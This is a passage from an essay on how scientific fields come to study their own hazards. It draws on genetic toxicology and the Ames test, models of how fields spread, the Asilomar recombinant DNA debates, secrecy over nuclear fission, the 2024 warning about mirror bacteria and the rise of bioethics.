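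In *The Ames Test* (2024), an episode of the Science History Institute's podcast Distillations, Frickel remarked that the first generation did not really think of themselves as environmental scientists. Some took up environmental language because it helped to sell the science. Allen's (2005) review of Frickel's book describes how the founders' main warning also shifted over time, from the genes of future generations towards cancer. Cancer was probably an easier case to make to a Congress that was funding President Nixon's "war on cancer".

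### The Ames test

The standard test for whether a chemical caused cancer was to expose at least 50 mice to it for two years and then look for tumours. In the 1970s this could cost a quarter of a million dollars per chemical. Laboratories could test a few dozen substances at a time, and about 60,000 were on the market.

In 1964, the biochemist Bruce Ames read the list of ingredients on a packet of potato chips and began to wonder whether any of them caused mutations. In 1973 he published a much cheaper test. It uses bacteria with a defect that stops them from making histidine, a nutrient they need to grow. A technician spreads the bacteria on a plate with almost no histidine and adds the chemical. If the chemical causes mutations, some will happen to repair the defect, and the repaired bacteria will multiply into colonies that the technician can count within a couple of days. A positive result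 does not prove that the chemical causes cancer in people, but it shows which chemicals are worth putting through the expensive test.

Ames did not patent the test, and he gave his bacteria free to anyone who asked, including tobacco and chemical companies. More than 60 major companies were using the test by 1976. He suggested that Arlene Blum, a biophysical chemist, try it on Tris, a flame retardant that made up 5 to 10 percent of the weight of some children's pyjamas. Tris was one of the strongest mutagens they had seen, and regulators banned it from children's sleepwear in 1977, three months after their paper came out.

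The test probably did not start the field, because the Environmental Mutagen Society was already four years old when Ames published, and its membership had grown fastest before then. The test made mass screening affordable, so it probably helped the field to last and made the 1976 law easier to carry out. But it also grew out of concern that already existed. Ames said he came into the field because he was worried about man-made chemicals, and Frickel recalls many people trying to develop quick tests at the time.

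Ames later changed his mind about the danger. Other scientists used his test on food and found mutagens in coffee, tomatoes and broccoli, and by the 1980s he was arguing that tiny doses of synthetic chemicals were probably harmless. This dismayed environmental groups, and the chemical industry quoted him. Whether or not he was right, research that began in alarm had produced evidence that some of the alarm was excessive, which is also a useful result for safety research.

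### How far the movement came from inside

Veterans of genetic toxicology tend to describe its origins as a natural development. *Reflections on the Origins and Evolution of Genetic Toxicology*, written by several of them, presents the field as a metamorphosis of earlier mutation research. According to Frickel, such accounts usually credit a steady accumulation of data, new techniques, Hollaender's leadership, and a timely wave of public concern about the environment.

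Frickel thinks this is seriously incomplete. Before 1969, very few laboratories compared their results on chemical mutagens with anyone else's, and researchers formed networks around the organism they worked on, such as the fruit fly, rather than around mutation itself. The field was therefore far from finished when public concern arose, and scientists had to build it despite the indifference of colleagues committed to basic research. They were also not simply following the public. They often thought environmental activists were being irrational, and they directed their own activism at review panels, journals and training courses, where it would change what other scientists did.

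This is good evidence that members of the field did the organising, but weaker evidence that they would have succeeded in a different decade. Most of what the field needed, apart from money and politics, was available long before 1969, and government officials were acting at the same time as the scientists. *Genes and Environment*, a history of a Japanese journal in the field, dates American proposals for testing pesticides and pharmaceuticals to 1969 and 1970. Oak Ridge was a government laboratory, and the society's second annual conference had corporate sponsors. Allen concludes that the scientific knowledge would have been useless for founding a field without an impetus from society. One case can't establish that, but the long silence after the letters of 1950 is some evidence for it.

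Geneticists also had an advantage that many fields lack, because their field had not created the dangerous products. A geneticist who found that a pesticide caused mutations threatened the chemical industry and perhaps embarrassed some toxicologists, but did no harm to genetics. Since the geneticists were outsiders to chemistry, we can learn rather little from their case about whether chemists would have raised the alarm themselves.

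Genetic toxicology has lasted, and by 2017 it had 13 national and regional societies with about 4,000 members, according to *The general Assembly of the International Association of Environmental Mutagenesis and Genomics*. Frickel calls the field a modest success. Most of its work is done in federal agencies and national laboratories, and it never gained the university departments that let a discipline train and hire its own people. Regulation may therefore sustain the field, as university departments sustain chemistry.

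### Conditions without mechanisms

Even someone who accepts this history can doubt how much the general theory explains, as Little does in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, another post on Understanding Society. Frickel and Gross list conditions under which a movement is likely to emerge and succeed. They insist that a theory must specify the mechanisms by which a field's surroundings influence a movement, but apart from some sketches they seldom do so for particular institutions. Little prefers the approach of the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that episodes of protest differ too much for common conditions to explain them, but that the same small mechanisms recur across them.

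The objection matters in practice because someone who knows that resources help still doesn't know whether a professorship, a journal or a summer school would help most, or which should come first. The second proposition is also partly circular, since a movement whose members hold secure posts and edit journals has already largely succeeded.

In the interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel said that case studies by design do not produce general knowledge and reveal relatively little about the wider conditions that produce movements. He wanted studies that compare disciplines and countries, and asked whether some areas of science tend not to produce movements at all. That last question matters most for safety research. He and Gross included failed movements among their examples, but those movements left manifestos and memoirs for historians to study. Historians have almost no evidence to find where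 nobody ever organised. At the time of the interview, Frickel was still looking for a way to identify movements systematically across many fields.

### New methods as triggers

Methods may matter more than organisers. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 fields and concluded that a new method or tool had made each one possible. Particle detectors launched high-energy physics, and randomised controlled trials started experimental economics. Microscopes, spectrometers, X-ray devices and new statistical techniques each made more than ten fields possible. Krauss found no comparable common link in theories, large teams, extra funding or luck.

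This is the opportunity model on a large scale. If the model is right, a field will start studying a danger soon after someone invents a way to measure it.

The study starts from fields that exist, so it can't show how often a new method is enough to create one. If every successful field had a new method behind it, methods may be necessary, but many other new methods may have led to nothing. Finding out would require starting from a list of methods and following each one forward. In addition, about a quarter of the fields in the sample are themselves methods, such as X-ray crystallography, and for those the finding is close to true by definition.

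From 1941, scientists could detect mutations caused by chemicals, but they did not build the field of genetic toxicology around the hazard until 1969. A defender of Krauss could answer that the early techniques were too slow to deal with thousands of chemicals, so the enabling method arrived only with Ames. In that case, the field's organisers came before its enabling method. Krauss leaves room for them in *Science of science*, which argues that tools limit what scientists can study, while economic, social and historical influences shape what they study within those limits. When scientists can already measure a danger, those influences are of more interest than the tools.

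### When a field can look after itself

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied when a field becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it can attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. They went through the histories of ten academic fields that aim to develop a technology, including fusion power, RNA vaccines and quantum computing, and recorded for each year whether each of 29 possible influences was present.

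Eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining, taking a median of 18 years from the first deliberate work, with a range from 5 years for genetic circuits to 63 for cultured meat. Cultured meat shows that a field can remain fragile late in its development. It had press coverage and a published roadmap by 2010, but the Dutch government had recently stopped paying for much of the work, and Snodin and Kinniment thought the field could have faded away. They judged that it was safe three years later, when a researcher served a cultured hamburger at a televised tasting and companies were forming.

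Some of their results don't fit the theory of movements well. Many of the eight fields had no prestigious advocate in the year they became self-sustaining, though Frickel and Gross could reply that eminent people matter for starting a movement and can leave later. All eight had funding of at least about $2 million a year, in today's money, from sources that tolerated failure. The two fields that never became self-sustaining had also had such funding for a decade or more, so it was evidently not sufficient.

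The two unsuccessful fields were atomically precise manufacturing, which aims to build objects atom by atom, and a programme to reverse human ageing. Unlike the other eight, they had no early prototype and faced open criticism from mainstream scientists. The critics may have been right that the goals were out of reach, which would explain both the criticism and the lack of prototypes, so the criticism itself may not have caused the fields to fail. Snodin also warns that they found these two fields through futurist communities, which may be drawn to ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject.

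There are other reasons for caution. The same person usually judged both the influences on a field and the year it became self-sustaining, after 10 to 20 hours of reading, and could easily have favoured a year when several influences seemed to coincide. Some influences, such as a network of researchers in regular contact, are nearly part of what "self-sustaining" means. None of the ten fields exists mainly to study a danger, and a safety field may have nothing to exhibit like a working reactor or an edible hamburger. The closest equivalent is perhaps a cheap demonstration of the harm, such as a plate of mutated bacteria.

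### Contagion models

Researchers mostly learn a new topic from people who already work on it, so several scholars, including William Goffman and Vaun Newill in 1964, have used the mathematics of epidemics to model how ideas spread. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) explains that in Goffman and Newill's model, a scientist catches an idea from a paper and then writes another paper that can infect other scientists. An epidemic develops from a single case only if the numbers of infected scientists and infectious papers both rise.

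Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, fitted a more detailed model to six fields. They divided researchers into four groups. S are susceptible, meaning that they might take up the idea. E have met it and are learning it. I are publishing on it and can pass it on, and R have stopped. N is everyone together. The groups change as follows:

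dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Λ is the rate at which new people enter the pool, β is how often contact with an adopter leads to recruitment, 1/κ is the average length of the apprenticeship, and 1/γ is how long someone goes on publishing. The ρ term lets repeated contact speed up learning. R₀ = β/γ is the number of people one adopter recruits while almost everyone is still susceptible. If R₀ is below 1, each generation of adopters is smaller than the last.

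| Field | Apprenticeship (years) | Time active (years) | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Prions (the proteins behind mad cow disease) | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Quantum computing | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Ideas spread more slowly than most diseases, but people can keep passing them on for years. The model has nine adjustable numbers and the curves are smooth, so its close fit to all six curves is less impressive than it sounds. The figure of 64 for cosmological inflation is not very reliable, because that fit depended mostly on how fast the pool of physicists grew and hardly at all on the contact rate.

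All six fields took off, so they can't show what happens below the threshold. The model describes how a field spreads but explains little about why it began. A few people had written about quantum computing since the 1970s, but not many others had joined them. To fit the field's history, Bettencourt and colleagues had to manually start the supply of new researchers in 1990. Interest surged after 1994, when Peter Shor found a method by which a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Research on H5N1 took off because people in Hong Kong caught the virus in 1997. The equations don't distinguish between growth started by a new method and growth started by a visible harm.

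The two fields that study a danger, prions and bird flu, grew the least in output as they attracted more people. Doubling the number of new authors in a year multiplied the number of new papers by about 1.7 or 1.8, compared with 2.6 in quantum computing. Two fields are too few to support a rule, but it would be a mistake to assume that attracting twice as many people to a safety topic doubles the output.

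### An illustration: starting a field early and keeping it alive

A simpler version of the model shows what outside prompting can do. The numbers here are invented. While only a small part of the possible pool has joined, the number of adopters, I, changes according to

dI/dt = e + (b − g)I

Here b is the number of people each adopter recruits per year, g is the share of adopters who leave each year, and e is the number of people outsiders bring in each year, for instance by funding their positions.

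Suppose b is 0.3 and g is 0.2. The field then grows by about 10 percent a year without any help, so if it starts with 10 adopters, it reaches 40 after about 14 years. An advocate who gets it started with 40 brings its growth forward by about 14 years, though the field would have existed anyway. That head start could be extremely valuable. If the harm arrives in year 15, about 180 people will be working on it instead of 45.

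Suppose b is 0.15 and g is 0.25, so people leave faster than adopters replace them. Without outside help, the field dies out. If a funder brings in five people a year, the field levels off at 50 people, because at that size the five newcomers offset the net loss. When the funding stops, the field halves about every 7 years.

For quite a long time these two fields look much the same from outside:

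| Year | Self-sustaining field, starting with 10 people | Subsidised field, starting with none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 27 | 32 |
| 15 | 45 | 39 |
| 30 | 201 | 48 |

At year 10 the subsidised field is larger, and a funder who judged by headcount would be pleased with it. To tell the two fields apart, the funder would have to know who recruited the newcomers.

Philanthropic field-building often raises e by paying for people. A new method can raise b. If a method like the Ames test made the second field's topic so much easier to learn that recruitment doubled to 0.3, the field would grow by about 5 percent a year with no subsidy. A law that requires companies to buy the research lowers g by giving people a reason to stay. A new method or such a law can do more than a long series of grants, though either may be much harder to bring about.

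An early start can do more than save time when a field has very few members. If people join and leave at random at the rates of the self-sustaining field, a field with one founder has a two in three chance of dying out. That chance falls to about 30 percent with three founders and under 2 percent with ten. So an outsider who recruits the second and third members may well decide whether the field survives, but one who recruits the eleventh almost certainly doesn't.

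The other correction is that b can depend on the field's size. A field with 40 people can support a journal and an annual conference, which make recruiting easier. Suppose reaching 40 people raises b in the subsidised field from 0.15 to 0.3. At five recruits a year, the field reaches 40 people after about 16 years and then grows without help. A funder who left after ten years would see the field shrink away, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the topic could never have supported itself.

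## Fields whose own members raised the alarm

Scientists sometimes warn about their own work before it has hurt anyone. In 1939, a few physicists tried to persuade their colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Molecular biologists warned about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and a group of biologists and chemists warned about "mirror" bacteria in 2024. These cases look like the best evidence for the self-correction model, but scientists who notice a danger can hold back from the dangerous work without studying the danger, and the three groups did very different amounts of studying.

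### A student's plan and a phone call

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was learning to do this with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, planned to put SV40 genes into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy them for use in cancer research. She described the plan in June 1971 on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where Robert Pollack was leading a discussion of safety. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that Pollack objected at once.

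*E. coli* lives in the human gut, so a strain carrying tumour genes might spread from person to person. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Pollack worried particularly about laboratory workers. He phoned Berg and urged him not to do the experiment. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, says Berg agreed some months later to postpone it.

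Pollack taught a course on working with animal viruses. Berg had sent Mertz from his laboratory to take it because she knew a lot of molecular biology but little about growing animal cells. The objection therefore came from a neighbouring specialism, when Mertz explained the laboratory's plan to people who handled such viruses every day.

No outside group was pressing Berg, but politics had some influence. In 1969 Jim Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard had isolated a single gene and used the occasion to warn the public about genetic engineering. Mertz had then taken a course at MIT in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed the technology's possible medical, eugenic and military uses. She went ahead with SV40 partly because putting DNA into a bacterium seemed a long way from changing people's genes.

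In an account for the Nobel Prize website, Berg attributes the increased concern to better technology, above all the ability to clone DNA from almost any organism. At a Gordon Research Conference in June 1973, biologists heard that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined DNA from different plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) and grown the result in *E. coli*. The attendees voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences about the possible hazards and, by a much narrower margin, to publish the letter.

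The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The group also asked the NIH to oversee experiments that would test how dangerous such work was.

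About 140 scientists then met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed to resume most of the research under safeguards that became stricter as the suspected risk rose, and the NIH turned these into guidelines in June 1976. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes 2026, MIT Technology Review), the historian Luis Campos says that the meeting was messy and that participants did not start on guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability. So even in the most famous example of scientists governing themselves, outsiders gave an important push.

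### Testing the danger

Some safety research followed. In 1975 British researchers fed human volunteers *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used, and found that it usually disappeared from the gut within days. This was reassuring, but a strain that dies out in most people may still survive in someone who is ill or taking antibiotics.

The scientists at Asilomar wanted bacteria that could not live outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham who had called for a broader pause than Berg's, set out to make them. He disabled a gene that K-12 needs to build its cell wall, so that the bacteria would burst unless someone fed them a chemical that is scarce in the human gut. Some survived by surrounding themselves with a sticky sugar, so he also had to remove their ability to make it. The work took about a year, though he had expected it to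 take weeks. In 1976 the NIH approved the strain, χ1776, for experiments that required a host with less than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. The strain was unpopular because it was hard to grow.

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and several colleagues at the NIH tested the original fear more directly. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. If bacteria could pass on a tumour virus, this experiment should have shown it. They worked in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and published in 1979. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. The team also put polyoma DNA into a virus that infects bacteria. Injecting this virus did infect mice when it carried two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, although far less efficiently than polyoma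 itself.

Most molecular biologists took the results as evidence that cloning a virus in bacteria made it safer. Some critics thought the injected double copies showed a route of infection that doesn't exist in nature. Both had a point. The experiments made the disaster Pollack feared look very unlikely, but they tested only one virus and one strain of bacteria.

Curtiss had already changed his mind. In 1977 he told the director of the NIH that foreign DNA in K-12 endangered nobody except perhaps a very careless worker. That June, specialists in gut bacteria and epidemics met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that scientists could hardly turn K-12 into an epidemic strain even if they tried. Few people with that expertise had been at Asilomar, and the field might have worried less from the start if the organisers had invited more of them.

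The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, before Rowe and Martin's full results came out. Containment rules and the need for a special laboratory had delayed the experiments, so their timing doesn't show that they were an afterthought. But molecular biologists had an unusual reason to want this safety research. Each result showing low risk freed them to do experiments they already wanted to do, and the guidelines created immediate demand for a strain like χ1776. The opportunity model explains this part of the story rather well. It also predicts that researchers would be less keen on a study likely to produce new restrictions.

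### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. A four-day meeting could not have settled everything, and accidents were the subject the participants could usefully address. But the omissions left a serious gap in what the field's safety work covered. At about this time, the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons.

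Critics whom Yi cites also object that the participants treated risk as a purely technical matter and left out people who might be affected. The discussions also left out money, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before Asilomar and during the pause that Berg's letter had requested. Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that a patent would help it enforce safety, but scientists at the University of California, San Francisco broke the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene. Yi finds little evidence that anyone was effectively controlling the technology.

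Historians such as Susan Wright have developed a harsher criticism, that the scientists acted to keep control of regulation themselves. Berg warned the meeting that someone else might impose standards if its recommendations looked self-serving. His warning makes that motive fairly clear, but it was probably one of several, because people who only wanted to avoid regulation would have done better to keep quiet in 1973. Still, the guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research, and several bills that would have covered private companies failed in Congress.

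In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderately risky recombinant DNA experiments, and some of its biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held televised hearings, and the city council asked for a pause on such work. It appointed a review board of local citizens, most of them without scientific training, who spent several months questioning experts.

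In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, such as a city biohazards committee, and the council made these recommendations law the next month. Scientists who had feared a ban were wrong about what ordinary people would decide. The board largely endorsed what the scientists had proposed, so the case gives only modest support to the view that Asilomar would have reached very different conclusions about laboratory safety if outsiders had taken part.

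### Secrecy over nuclear fission

Pollack later compared the situation in 1971 to the days before the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in England, had seen that problem coming as early as 1933, when he realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, the reaction might sustain itself and give off enormous energy. Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Szilard took out a secret patent and in 1935 proposed that physicists in the dangerous area share results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind then.

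In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. People who agree on the probability of a disaster can still disagree about precautions, so better evidence about the probability might not have settled their disagreement.

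The plan to hold back publication depended on the few laboratories able to do the crucial experiments. In March 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its finding that fission releases neutrons, and the Columbia physicists found the same independently. German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. Fermi reluctantly agreed to the plan, and Szilard's friends cabled Paris to propose that physicists still send papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing so that nobody lost credit for being first. Two prominent British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

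Joliot refused the proposal. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented agreement, and feared losing credit and the money he would need to develop nuclear power. A news release had wrongly suggested that an American group had already published his team's result. The proposal also seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks the French might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written.

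On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began to support research on uranium.

Szilard tried again in 1940. He held back a paper he had finished that February on how to build a reactor, and later persuaded others to delay theirs. He also asked the US government's uranium committee to act on secrecy, but at its April meeting it only suggested that the scientists censor themselves. He proposed paying young physicists extra to make up for publications they gave up, which was sensible given how science awards credit. That June Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled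 all American publication on fission. With German troops overrunning France, colleagues who would have refused six months earlier agreed.

Secrecy may have had large effects. At his colleagues' request, Fermi did not publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon was unsuitable and turned to deuterium, but never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

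This was restraint rather than safety research. Szilard and his friends restricted who could use the knowledge while continuing to develop it themselves, and Szilard helped persuade the US government to support the research. They were not looking for a way to make fission less dangerous, and withholding papers taught nobody anything about limiting the harm. Their fears were also largely about Hitler. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official 1945 account, Smyth attributes the early efforts mainly to foreign-born physicists, saying that American-born ones were unaccustomed to thinking about military uses. The campaign shows that members of a field can notice a danger early, but not that they will then study it.

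### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules have a handedness, or chirality, as gloves do. All known life builds DNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, because all of them would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended that nobody try to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in Science with a 299-page technical report, argued that immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond to reversed ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might be unable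 to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still find food, since ordinary *E. coli* can grow on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away.

Some of the scientists who signed the warning about mirror bacteria had earlier wanted to make them. Ornes describes a meeting in February 2019 at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and chose mirror bacteria. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, attended, and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared the first grant that followed. Both later signed the warning. Adamala has said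 she is embarrassed that she was not the first to raise the risks.

The danger had been raised decades earlier. In *Opening remarks* at a workshop, Smith (2025) pointed to a 1992 letter in Science saying that anyone who wanted to synthesise mirror life would "need to consider these matters in detail before getting started". Almost nobody did for nearly thirty years, because mirror life seemed too remote and the relevant people rarely met. Chemists did not know how far biologists had come in building cells, and biologists did not realise how large the mirror molecules made by chemists had become. Glass recalls that the 2019 meeting had no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. Experts on infection had made recombinant DNA look safer at Falmouth, but they made mirror life look more dangerous, so a field that doesn't consult them can either overestimate or underestimate a risk.

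### Who prompted the mirror life warning?

Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with effective altruism and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, began collecting research on catastrophic biological risks around 2016. Someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 the foundation began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt became worried, and in February 2022 he explained why to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake in his reasoning.

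Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, who could not find one either. He then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate. Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) names Szostak as a co-chair of the group behind the Science article. Through late 2023 and 2024, the group asked experts to refute the claim that mirror bacteria would threaten human existence. James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy, went with Relman to see Glass. James Smith, who now directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that he had worked with Glass and Szostak to coordinate the scientists.

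The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* page lists a 2024 grant under Wagstaff's name for "scientist-led dialogues". That description is fair but incomplete. Scientists did the checking and wrote the warning, and the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that neither the institute nor its participating staff received money for the research. But the foundation had asked the question, paid the first person to investigate it seriously, and helped recruit others.

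Unlike Pollack's alarm, then, the one over mirror life was prompted by outsiders. Information about the danger had been public since 1992, and the people best placed to act on it did nothing. This counts against a simple model in which fields correct themselves once the evidence is visible. The case doesn't fit the view that fields need outside pressure very well either. The outsiders mostly drew attention to the argument, and once Adamala, Glass and others looked at it, they turned against their own research plans without a law, a scandal or a large grant.

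Without the foundation, someone would quite possibly have raised the alarm later, as mirror cells came closer and an immunologist eventually heard about them. Smith says most synthetic biologists put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, although he thinks AI could shorten that considerably. A ten-year delay in noticing the danger would leave time to respond if mirror life were 30 years away, but would be too long if it were eight. The foundation certainly brought the warning forward, but nobody can say with much confidence whether the warning would have come too late without it.

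### Restraint since the warning

Restraint on mirror-life research has spread quickly. A team writing in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still aimed to create mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells, and the Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. A footnote to the policy includes creating mirror organisms in this category. The policy does not ban privately funded work or most purely computational design. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

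That policy covers much more than mirror life, and the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected to its breadth. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society said that shutting down several categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Restricting dangerous research can therefore also stop safety research.

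Research on the danger has grown more slowly. Adamala and colleagues suggested studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and developing ways to detect mirror bacteria, neither of which requires making the bacteria. The technical report was substantial safety research, although it mostly analysed existing evidence. But in an interview published in January 2026, Smith said about ten people were working full-time on the risk. Much of the organised activity has been discussion. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund sponsored a workshop at the National Academies and provides the secretariat for a group that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convened to recommend policies. The same few donors thus support much of the work, which may not yet be self-sustaining.

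A small research effort may be enough if the danger can be avoided, because treatments for mirror infections would then be unnecessary. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror organisms will arrive soon or prove threatening. Other sceptics note that certain sugars on microbes already come in both mirror-image forms and that immune systems recognise both. Experiments with mirror molecules could test some of these objections. They would be worth doing even if one is already convinced of the danger, because governments are more likely to maintain burdensome restrictions if the evidence is good.

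The harder dispute is about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. Adamala and others see it as a natural place to stop, because a mirror cell might follow fairly easily. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop it because it could make useful drugs more efficiently, and he thinks a living mirror cell is still far off. Scientists found it easy to give up mirror bacteria, which had few foreseeable uses, but their agreement has broken down over the first step with a plausible medical benefit.

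### Conditions for an alarm from inside

Few people were doing the dangerous work in any of these cases. In early 1939 only two groups were doing the decisive experiment on fission neutrons, and nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor. In 1974 only a handful of laboratories could clone genes. In fields this small, the people who need to agree can phone each other. But a single group could also defeat the whole plan, as Joliot's refusal showed.

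The hazards were also easy to name and picture, even for people who disagreed about how likely they were. They included a gut bacterium with cancer genes, a bomb in Hitler's hands and an infection that the immune system can't see. When a harm is slow or diffuse, such as a chemical building up in the environment, there is no obvious experiment to stop.

Eminent scientists mattered most after someone else had noticed the problem. Pollack was a young researcher and Szilard had no job in 1939. The warnings became effective when people like Berg, Breit, Relman and Szostak took them up. This fits Frickel and Gross's view that high-status members help a movement to emerge, and it suggests that the best thing a worried junior scientist can do is often to convince a senior one. If a field's leading figures are all committed to the dangerous work, there may be nobody to take up a warning.

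In these cases, little money was at stake yet. Berg gave up one line of experiments, and the 1974 pause lasted about seven months. Smith sees no strong commercial reason to make mirror life. People were less willing to hold back when they expected to make money. Joliot was thinking about industrial nuclear power, and the race to clone insulin put pressure on the new guidelines almost immediately. Warnings from inside a field are therefore most likely to work early, when the evidence is weakest. In genetic toxicology, the money at risk mostly belonged to chemical companies, which made it easier for geneticists to speak up.

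These conditions make sense, but three cases can't show how well they predict an alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over the past century 60 young fields had a serious hazard, few researchers, eminent members and little money at stake, and that scientists raised an alarm in only three. All three alarms would fit the conditions, yet no one would have raised an alarm in 95 percent of the fields that met them. Historians can't easily count the fields without alarms because those fields leave few records.

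Mirror life is a rare known case of a field leaving a danger largely unexamined for years. For most of the years after 1992, an observer would have seen a short letter of warning in a journal, followed by promising research on mirror molecules. If nobody had reopened the question, historians would have had little reason to look for the letter, and nobody would list mirror biology among the fields that failed to examine a danger.

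## Fields moved by outsiders

People outside a field can change what its members study by paying for work, making an argument the members have ignored, or getting a law passed. They can also do the work themselves and become the experts governments consult. In American medical ethics, outsiders did nearly all of this within about fifteen years.

### How doctors lost medical ethics

For most of the twentieth century, Americans treated doctors as the authorities on medical ethics, and doctors took the subject to mean little more than looking after patients competently and professionally. In the 1960s new treatments raised questions that this view did not answer. For example, long-term dialysis could keep people with failed kidneys alive, but hospitals had far too few machines, so someone had to choose who would get one. There were also scandals. In 1972 the public learned that the US Public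 Health Service, in its Tuskegee study, had spent forty years observing syphilis in hundreds of Black men without treating it.

Drawing on several histories, Muehlhauser (2017) reports in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* that most doctors saw bioethical questions as a distraction from practising medicine. Theologians and philosophers began to study these questions full-time and called themselves bioethicists. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had already studied the questions, and they had a lasting influence on early laws and rulings. Not all bioethics is safety research, but some clearly is. For example, the Belmont Report, written mainly by a philosopher at one of the new bioethics institutes, set out principles for protecting people who take part in experiments.

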